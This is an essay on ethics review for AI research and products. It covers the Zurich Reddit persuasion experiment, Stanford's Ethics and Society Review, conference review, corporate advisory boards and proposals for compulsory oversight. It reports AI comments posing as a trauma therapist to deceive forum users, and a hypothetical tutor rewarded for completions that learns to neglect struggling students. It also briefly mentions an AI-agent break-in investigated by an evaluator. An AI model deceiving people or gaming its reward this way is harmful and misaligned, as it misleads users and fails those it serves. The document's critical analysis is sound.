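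Neither the users nor the forum's moderators knew about the experiment, and Reddit says it didn't either. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers say that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they checked every comment for harmful content, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments.

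The Washington Post (2025) reported that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the plans for a project on reducing political polarisation, which included the Reddit experiment as one of four studies. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's opinions were not binding.

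The committee's last two pieces of advice match the main complaints users and moderators later made. The reviewers had the relevant expertise and foresaw the dispute, but the researchers overruled their advice, much as a product manager might overrule an ethics worker.

The researchers also changed the experiment after the review. According to the moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* calls this a clear violation of ethical oversight and also criticises the study for failing to control for other bots and deleted posts.

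The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, telling the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the conditions under which a committee might allow a study without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the study. Afterwards, the researchers must tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission,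 just as researchers need a head teacher's permission to run a study in a school.

The Zurich experiment arguably met the condition that no method without deception would work. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness without deception, using a downloaded copy of the same forum, but researchers cannot tell from old posts whether a new argument would change a reader's mind. The experiment probably failed the condition on risk, because an AI that poses as a trauma therapist is not part of daily life. Hurst admitted, however, that she might not have foreseen that the AI would do this.

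An American review board could have refused the study, and the researchers would have needed its approval to switch to personalised arguments. It might instead have waived the consent requirement, as the Common Rule allows in some circumstances, and let the experiment go ahead. The Zurich case is therefore better evidence against advisory review than against ethics review in general.

### How the Stanford process works

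In 2020 a group at Stanford University that included a computer scientist, a political scientist, a philosopher and a bioethicist set out to cover the risks that IRBs leave out. Microsoft's research ethics programme was one of their models. They had no law behind them, so they used money. AI researchers can often work without an IRB's approval, but they usually need grants. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) agreed not to release its grants until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Bernstein and colleagues describe six steps:

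1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal, usually of a page or more. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
2. HAI carries out its usual merit review and passes on only the proposals it wants to fund.
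3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a complementary perspective. The first panel's members came from departments as different as anthropology, medicine and computer science.
4. Each panellist writes comments for the researchers and gives a score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned), which the researchers do not see. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that cause the most concern.
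5. The panel clears some proposals at once. The other teams must reply, and the exchange continues by email or in a meeting until the panel accepts their commitments. The chairs handle this correspondence so that panellists can criticise colleagues anonymously.
6. The ESR makes a recommendation to HAI, which takes the final decision and releases the money.

The second half of the statement was a response to early applicants, who tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, which did nothing to reduce it.

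The score helps the chairs decide where to focus the panel's time. The panel can also ask a team to answer a single specialist's objection in words, so the objection isn't lost in an average. Bernstein and colleagues thought that different panellists would show a similar level of concern about the same proposal, but had not tested whether those panellists would raise the same issues.

### Tutors that favour the easiest pupils

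In one of the first large proposals, six academics in computer science, education and psychology wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the research to justify replacing teachers, and whose data would train the system. It also asked what the system would learn to do if its goal was to keep students engaged over the long term.

A hypothetical example shows why the last question matters. Suppose an hour of extra help raises the course completion rate from 70% to 85% in a well-off group, and from 30% to 35% in a group whose members often drop out. A system rewarded for each student who finishes gains three times as much per hour of help given to the first group, so it will learn to neglect the students who most need a tutor. Nobody has to intend this, and the overall completion rate will look good. The cost label in the health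 algorithm had the same kind of fault, but here the panel raised the problem before the researchers received money to build anything.

The researchers' replies on all three points satisfied the panel. They cited evidence that teachers are among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI, and promised to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room. A team member who specialised in inclusive education would lead the work on representation, and the team would test whether the system worked for different groups of students. They said that finding an answer to the question about the system's goal was part of the research, and promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout.

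The promise about teachers constrains the design, and an outsider could check whether the team kept it. The reply about the goal is much weaker because it commits the team only to keep thinking about the problem. That may be all anyone could offer at that stage, but the team could do that and still build a tutor that neglected struggling students. Bernstein and colleagues wrote too early to say what the team eventually built.

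Other commitments were even weaker. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work had acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse them. When the panel asked for specific safeguards, the team explained how it would protect its own data, but not what should happen once somebody sold the technology. It finally agreed to describe its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper. Those descriptions might influence other researchers, but they wouldn't restrain an employer who bought the sensors.

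The panel could also be wrong, and it sometimes accepted correction. It asked one team studying sea levels how they would share their findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers explained that living near an ice sheet does not necessarily make a community more exposed to rising seas, and the panel dropped the question. One of the researchers later said that they would have had to answer it anyway on a bureaucratic form.

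### What changed in the first year

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a reply on all six proposals for large grants and 10 of the 35 for smaller "seed" grants, and eventually supported all 41. Panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned for 26 of the seed proposals, including 18 of the 25 that the panel cleared without asking for a reply. This is fairly good evidence that outside readers notice risks that applicants miss, although one engineer said their team had already thought of most of what the panel suggested.

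The evidence that projects changed is weaker. Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed-grant projects answered a survey by Bernstein and colleagues, and 58% of respondents said the ESR had influenced their project's design. If nobody from the other 12 projects would have agreed, the figure for all 35 would be roughly 38%.

In longer interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made to their project. Six said it was too early but expected some influence, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that worried the panel.

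Ethics review led to substantial changes in some projects. Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) describes a project led by the civil engineer Sarah Billington on buildings that sense how their occupants feel and adapt to them. The panel feared that employers would use the sensors to watch their staff. The team had already been thinking about privacy but had not fully considered how a future employer might use the system. It began looking for new ways to anonymize the data and studying how people do and don't want such information used.

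Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge limits in their evaluation. They did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, so they have no baseline, and they had no comparison group of projects that did not go through the review. Some applicants had chosen this grant programme because it included the ESR, and were probably more interested in ethics than most. All the respondents said they would go through the process again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to reply would do so only if they had to.

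The most important missing measure is how much harm the ESR prevented. In the survey, 73% of respondents thought the ESR had made public criticism of a project less likely. But a project can escape criticism because it is harmless or because nobody notices the harm. Measuring harm would require following projects for years after they left the university, and most research never becomes a product.

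The process refuses nobody, and it is unclear whether this is a strength or a weakness. The founders regard refusal as a last resort, and researchers who expect help have less reason to hide problems than those who expect a verdict. But applicants who know that every project eventually passes may offer the least that the panel will accept. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects. Bernstein and colleagues recognise that an overly gentle panel could do little more than make projects look ethical.

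The researchers were willing to give the panel more power. No one surveyed disagreed more than slightly with letting it reject proposals. But in interviews, several engineers were uneasy about this. One worried that grants would come to depend on a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. A medical researcher pointed out that an IRB would be in trouble if it kept passing harmful studies, whereas the ESR would not. Others wanted the panel to say how serious its concerns were, not just list them. A product team weighing a warning against a delay would want the same information.

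### The ESR since then

The process has lasted and grown. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million, according to a submission by its organisers to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder of research. Stanford HAI (2024) lists the risks that came up most often in the institute's projects:

| Risk | Share of projects |
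|---|---|
| Bias in data or results | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening existing inequalities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the tool | 34% |
| Leaving out the communities affected | 26% |
| Users misapplying or misreading the tool | 23% |

The list may reflect reviewers' habits as well as the actual dangers. It has no separate entry for emotional dependence, which the psychologist in the companion-app example feared. That may be because few of the projects were chatbots for lonely people, or because nobody thought to ask about it.

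The submission also describes how the review can reveal a danger that a team had not considered. Researchers who planned to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic read an example in the ESR's instructions and realised that someone could use their software to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it. The panel asked for more, so the researchers consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The ESR then began developing its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

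The organisers now say that when they believe a project's benefits do not outweigh its risks, they explain why to the researchers and inform the funder. They do not say how often this has happened, and the submission contains no new figures on how many projects changed. The best evidence on the ESR's influence is still the survey from its first year.

The organisers wanted the NSF to adopt a similar process. The NSF already judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts". But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that funders' instructions tend to mention only public benefits, which gives applicants little reason to discuss harms.

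### Review after the work is done

AI conferences have tried something similar at the end of a project. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. The next year it introduced ethics guidelines, under which it conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one. Reviewers at ICLR can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. By then the authors have usually collected the data, built the system and run the experiments. A reviewer who objects to how they obtained the data can ask them to describe their methods more carefully, but it is too late to get people's consent before the data is collected.

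| | Risks considered | When | If reviewers object |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | to the people studied | before the study begins | the study cannot go ahead |
| ESR | to society | before the grant arrives | the money waits, and the funder decides |
| Conference ethics review | those in a finished paper | after the research | the paper may be rejected, but the authors can submit it elsewhere |

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined what authors do after reviewers flag their papers for ethical concerns. They used ICLR because it publishes reviews even for rejected papers. In 185,194 reviews, they found flags on 2,498 papers, of which 1,857 were later rejected or withdrawn. They found later public versions of 446 of those papers and compared them with the originals.

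In 217 cases, nothing relevant to the flag had changed. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed how they wrote about the problem, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76 papers, or 17%, showed a change in the research or in procedures such as consent and access to data. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. Reviewers at the next conference would not know about the earlier flag and might well not raise it again. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees rarely asked for an ethics review of the same paper.

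This doesn't prove that the authors were wrong to leave their work alone, because Nishi and colleagues did not assess whether each flag was justified. In six of the 25 cases they read closely, the authors were already following the practice in question. The study also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have had to make changes, and projects that authors gave up because of a flag. Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview, and one of them called review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

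The 17% is better compared with the four of 16 ESR interviewees (25%) who could name a concrete change than with the ESR's 58%, which is self-reported and includes any influence at all. With so few people, the difference between 25% and 17% could easily be chance, although the six who said it was too early might have raised the ESR's figure later. The argument for early review therefore rests less on these numbers than on the common-sense point that a plan is easier to change than a finished experiment.

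The ESR's organisers could get better evidence by using Nishi's method. They have the original proposals, the panel's comments and the researchers' written commitments, and could compare them with the papers that came out of each project. If they also let a random half of the low-risk proposals skip the panel after the researchers had written a statement, they could separate the effect of the panel's advice from the effect of having to think about the risks.

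Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require an ethics submission before the full paper, and to make authors who resubmit disclose earlier flags in confidence. But reviewers at that early stage can only judge what researchers intend to do. The ESR's founders therefore planned to ask for an update in each project's annual report to its funder. Annual updates would suit a three-year project, but the Zurich researchers changed their method and finished their experiment in about four months.

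## Review bodies inside companies and what they could take from academic practice

The Zurich researchers changed their experiment without asking anyone, and product teams can usually do the same. But since 2013, several technology companies have set up bodies to review their own work, and the earliest borrowed from university ethics boards.

### Reviewing studies

Microsoft Research started an ethics review programme in 2013 and registered its board with the US government as an IRB. The anthropologist Mary Gray has chaired the board, which gave a social scientist the power to stop a study. But the board reviews research, so a product team's A/B test normally falls outside its remit. Microsoft publishes little about how often the board changes or refuses a study, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

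Facebook built its review process after a scandal. For one week in January 2012, it hid some of the positive or negative posts by friends from the feeds of 689,003 users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. Facebook asked for no consent beyond the terms users accepted when they joined. Cornell University, where the outside researchers had worked on the study, decided that its ethics board did not need to review it, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the academics saw only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent, but accepted that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule.

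In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the legal scholar Michelle Meyer argued against critics of Facebook's feed experiment that few people would have objected if the company had changed everybody's feed without a test, although the change would have affected far more users and nobody would have learned its effects. A company that reviews studies but not untested product changes may therefore give product teams a reason to stop running studies.

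In October 2014, Facebook announced new rules requiring closer review of research proposals that dealt with something deeply personal, such as emotions, or with a particular group, such as people of a certain age. Two employees, Jackman and Kanerva (2016), describe the review system in *Evolving the IRB*. A manager who knew the subject read each proposal first and could approve routine ones. Harder cases went to a standing group of five employees that included experts in law and ethics.

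The group decided whether a study could run but had no say in whether the company acted on the results. Facebook largely didn't act on its studies of teenagers' mental health.

### Outsiders who could only advise

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council of outsiders that would meet four times that year to discuss the company's hardest questions about AI. The members included a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a former US diplomat, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James's appointment because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and the economist resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

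Since the council gave no advice, its collapse is not evidence about whether outside advice works. But Google had combined two purposes: finding out whether a product will harm people, which requires members with relevant training, and hearing from a politically divided public, which requires members who disagree about values. Google never said clearly which it wanted, so its staff could reasonably ask what each member was there to contribute.

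Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an advisory board in 2018 with academics, police leaders and civil-liberties advocates. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board also published its reports, so outsiders could compare the company's conduct with the advice.

In spring 2022, Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for Taser drones that could stop school shootings. The plans went far beyond the trial the board had rejected. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Smith said he had meant to start a public discussion and regretted that the members had left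 before the company could answer their questions.

So the resignations, or the publicity they brought, seem to have achieved what the vote had not. But each member can apply this kind of pressure only once. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, a use the first board had advised against. Face recognition had improved in six years, so the company may have had good reasons to reconsider, but most of the people who had given the advice were no longer there to question those reasons.

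### OpenAI's council and the erotic chatbot

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names eight founding members from psychology, psychiatry, public health, child development and the study of how people use computers. A version of the announcement online in June 2026 lists only six, omitting Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford without explanation.

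OpenAI's wellness council was set up to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI, but the company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI had already consulted several members informally about parental controls. They helped it choose which controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. The council had no suicide prevention expert, as Belanger (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*. This gap mattered because a lawsuit had by then accused ChatGPT of acting as a teenager's suicide coach.

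Hours after the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults. He wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax its restrictions. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's moral police, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

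In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on what it called adult mode. The members reportedly opposed it unanimously, arguing that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had told the council that it would go ahead despite these concerns.

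OpenAI had figures that supported the second objection, but nobody had a comparable figure for emotional dependence. OpenAI's software for guessing users' ages had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With some 100 million users under eighteen each week, that error rate would let through as many as 12 million of them. OpenAI said that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

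The company also had substantive arguments for its plan. Adults can buy erotic novels, and OpenAI planned to offer only text, with no images, voice or video. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek real-world relationships, as Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. A psychologist can estimate how many users will become dependent, but has no special authority on how much risk an adult should be free to take. The members' shared interest in well-being also makes their unanimity weaker evidence than eight independent votes would be. But OpenAI had picked them, and advisers have little obvious reason to oppose the company that chose them.

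OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March, saying that other work mattered to more users. "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults," it told the *Journal*, but it wanted more time. Later that month it put the feature on hold indefinitely. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making any decision.

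The stated reason for the research is close to the council's first objection, so the advice may have had some effect. But OpenAI had several other reasons to shelve the feature. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. Some employees thought the product didn't fit OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that their concern may have decided the matter. OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the council had objected, which supports that view.

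TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax'* reported that OpenAI's head of product policy, who had criticised the plan, left the company in disputed circumstances during the same period. The timing alone does not prove that the criticism was the reason. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

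The council has kept working on other features. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) credited it with helping with a "trusted contact" option for adults. Its known influence has mostly been on how OpenAI builds features it had already decided to build.

### What each body could see and stop

| | Members | When it reviewed | What it saw | What it could stop | What it published |
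|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research | an IRB with an anthropologist as chair | before a study | the study plan | the study | little about its decisions |
| Facebook | five employees | before a study | the proposal | the study | a description of the process |
| Google | eight outsiders | never met | nothing | nothing | nothing, though Google planned a report |
| Axon | twelve outsiders in 2022 | usually before a launch | products in development | nothing | reports and a resignation statement |
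| OpenAI | eight outsiders | three months after Altman announced adult mode | a briefing on its progress | nothing | no verdict; a newspaper reported it |

None of the five bodies had both independent members and the power to stop a product. Only two could block anything, and they reviewed research. The outside boards that considered products could only advise.

At Axon, publication partly made up for that, because a departure from the board's published advice was news. At OpenAI, the public learned of the council's objection about two months later, from people who spoke to a reporter. Such disclosures are an unreliable way to hold a company to account, and they may also make the company more careful about what it tells its advisers.

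### What carries over from universities

Stanford holds back grants until reviewers are satisfied, and a company could do the same with computing time, staff or permission to launch. Withholding computing time would work well for a new model, because somebody must approve the budget for a large training run, but it would hardly affect a memory feature, which mostly reuses an existing model. Withholding staff works early, before a team has spent months on its plan, but a manager can often borrow two engineers without asking. Requiring permission to launch covers everything that reaches users, although by then the company has spent the money and may have announced a date. A light check before staff are assigned and a stricter one before launch would cover most products.

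Companies sometimes hold products back. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But OpenAI set that bar and judged the result itself, whereas a university researcher can't chair the institutional review board meeting on their own study.

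Companies can adopt early review easily and at little cost. It should happen before the public announcement as well as before the engineering. Once a chief executive has promised a feature, an adviser who opposes it is asking the company to back down publicly. OpenAI could have asked its new council about adult mode the week before Altman's post, when the members met its staff in person.

A company can also adopt the ESR's practice of using a second reader from outside the project's field, but that reader's expertise has to match the danger the product poses. A council on well-being without a specialist in suicide prevention lacks expertise in the very harm that the lawsuits are about. Because reviewers agree with each other so little, a product that could make ill people worse needs two clinicians to review it.

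Written commitments may be the most useful part, because good advice inside a company can be dropped without anyone deciding against it. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's safety researchers, who had worked on a study of heavy users with a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that ChatGPT should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The colleagues may have been right about the study, but if the company had required a written answer, somebody would have had to state that objection and perhaps order a better study.

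The records of the ESR and ICLR suggest that universities are weakest at later checks. A company is better placed to make them because it can see how its product behaves every day. It also has reason to let outsiders check. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that protections OpenAI had promised in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as described, as Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. When a company promises a safeguard, it should therefore also set a date for an outsider to test it.

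Some academic habits are better left behind, such as averaging reviewers' scores, taking months to reply and expecting people to do the work unpaid.

### A chatbot memory goes through review

Suppose the company with the companion app builds a process from these parts and puts its long-term memory feature through it. All the figures are invented.

The product manager first writes two pages explaining what the app would store, who would get the feature, what result would count as success, what could go wrong and what the team would do about it. Engineers start work only after five reviewers have replied. The reviewers are two clinicians, one of whom works outside the company and treats people with delusions; a lawyer who knows the rules on minors; a privacy engineer from another team; and a customer support worker who reads complaints. Each writes comments before seeing anyone else's, to keep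 their judgements independent.

The outside clinician objects that the app could store a delusion as a fact. If a man says once that his neighbours are poisoning him, the app might ask three weeks later whether they are still doing it. The team agrees to record such statements as things the user said, and never to raise them unprompted. The second clinician wants the app to remember any talk of suicide, but the lawyer replies that New York's new law appears to forbid this for users under eighteen. Reviewers cannot waive a statute, so a named executive decides to switch the memory off for minors in New York and rely on what they say in the current session, and records the reason.

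| Stage | What the reviewers see | What stops the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | the two pages, earlier test results and a sample of complaints | an objection without a written answer |
| Prototype | conversations with 30 simulated users over 20 sessions each, from histories the clinicians wrote | one case in which the app builds on a delusion or forgets an adult's talk of suicide |
| Trial | loneliness scores after three months for 1,600 volunteers with memory and 1,600 without | a result that leaves a meaningful rise in loneliness possible |
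| After launch | complaints, crisis referrals and every change to the memory or the model | a broken commitment, or a new model that hasn't passed the prototype test |

The trial puts the burden of proof on the company. The clinicians decide in advance that the smallest rise in loneliness worth worrying about is a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The feature proceeds only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups excludes a rise that large. With 1,600 people in each group, the interval extends about 0.07 standard deviations either side of the result. If memory has no effect on loneliness, the feature has about an 80% chance of passing. Harmless features would fail more often in a smaller trial, so the team has a reason to recruit enough people.

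The trial could still miss a small increase in crises or a harm that takes a year to appear, and simulated users don't behave exactly like real ones. Monitoring after launch has to cover these gaps as far as possible.

The chief executive can still overrule the reviewers, but must sign a statement of reasons that goes to the directors along with the original objection. After fifty features, the company would have a dated list of warnings, decisions and outcomes, and could work out how often each reviewer's warnings come true.

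### Oversight that loosens

Staged checks are already in use for medical AI. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the safeguards in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

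The scheme puts most of the doctors' time where the uncertainty is greatest. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, especially since a physician can usually spot a bad prescription by reading it.

Companion apps are harder to review because a user can become steadily more dependent through conversations that each look harmless. A reviewer who reads 500 of them might find nothing wrong. For such a product, the company should consider how much time has passed, as well as how many conversations it has reviewed, before loosening its checks. It should tighten them again whenever it changes the model, because 500 good decisions by the old model are weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

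### Weekly releases, cost and box-ticking

A company that updates its app every week can't put each change through a three-month trial. Universities faced a milder version of this problem, and the Common Rule lets low-risk studies avoid review by the full board. A product team could answer a short form that asks whether a change affects minors, health, memory or emotional tone, and send the change to the reviewers only if it does.

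Screening can work better than reviewing everything. In the earlier example of 1,000 features, a specialist who read them all brought the total loss down to 325. Suppose the form sends only 200 features to the specialist, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones, and the specialist flags 24 harmful features and 16 harmless ones. The company loses 40 from delays and 260 from the 26 harmful features that get through. The total loss is 300, and the specialist reads only a fifth as many features. The loss is lower because the specialist sees fewer harmless features and so wrongly flags fewer of them. If the form caught fewer than 36 of the 50 harmful features, the company would lose less by having the specialist read everything.

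The same arithmetic partly resolves the complaint about cost. If five reviewers each spend ten hours on a feature at $200 an hour, the review costs $10,000. Reviewing 1,000 features would cost $10 million, and reviewing 200 would cost $2 million. A large company can afford either, but a start-up with six employees cannot. The start-up might share a panel with other small firms or buy the service, as drug companies do when they pay commercial IRBs to review their trials. The delay caused by review is harder to reduce than the expense.

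Teams that must fill in a form will learn which answers avoid a review. Reviewers can also start approving things out of habit, as Meta's seem to have done with its 200 pages of chatbot rules. A company could check for both problems by occasionally submitting a realistic proposal with a serious danger hidden in it, much as airports test their baggage screeners. It could also count how often review changes anything. If the panel has approved 200 features without altering one, it probably isn't doing its job, unless the teams are unusually careful.

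### Secrecy

Companies have reason to keep unfinished products from outsiders, who might leak a design or later work for a rival. Journal and grant reviewers also read unpublished ideas, and they mostly keep them confidential. A company should not be able to hide that its reviewers objected, or that it prevented them from examining a product.

OpenAI began to test such an arrangement in November 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations whose staff would examine its safety work from the inside, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).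 Another, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics say the access is too narrow. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that outsiders find their blind spots by talking to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that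 it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but judges that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

All four organisations specialise in AI, and most of their work concerns what models might do against their developers' wishes. OpenAI would not learn from the pilot whether a lonely user is becoming dependent on ChatGPT. But the pilot's terms would suit a clinician just as well, particularly the right to say publicly what the company refused to show.

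### Who can dismiss a reviewer

A reviewer whose income depends on the company has a reason to agree with it. Universities have the same problem, since IRB members often work for the institution that wants the grant. But a company could copy the rule that no official can approve what the IRB has refused. It could also appoint reviewers for fixed terms and let only its board of directors remove them.

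The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI shows why the power to remove people matters. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, but said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

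The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also warned that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

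Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge the case, outsiders would need to see the messages and know how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. An independent body that investigated such cases before a dismissal took effect would protect honest reviewers and spare companies with good grounds for dismissal from suspicion.

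### Making review compulsory

Every arrangement described so far, apart from Utah's, depends on a company's willingness to continue it. Google, for example, ended its council in an afternoon. A compulsory system would remove that dependence, along with the advantage that a less careful rival gains by skipping review.

The most detailed current proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for a law requiring the most advanced AI laboratories to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The law would also let the government block dangerous training runs. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His objection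 has some merit, because large laboratories can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can. It would be weaker if the requirements applied only above a threshold that small firms don't reach.

Most international proposals are less binding. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, promises outside testing only "where appropriate". Britain wants the G20 countries to agree on independent checks in 2027, but only in principle. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) proposes an international institute to strengthen safeguards and standards for young people. Reviewers could use such standards to argue with a product team, but only a law or contract could give them the power to delay a launch.

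Amodei's plan targets the laboratories that build the strongest models. It would probably not cover a small firm that rents one of those models, adds a long-term memory and sells the result to lonely people. Medical regulation wouldn't cover the firm either unless it claimed to treat an illness, and Woebot's closure suggests that such a claim can place a heavy burden on a company. If lawmakers wanted a clinician to review such products before release, they would have to base the requirement on what a product does to people, much as New York did when it defined an AI companion.
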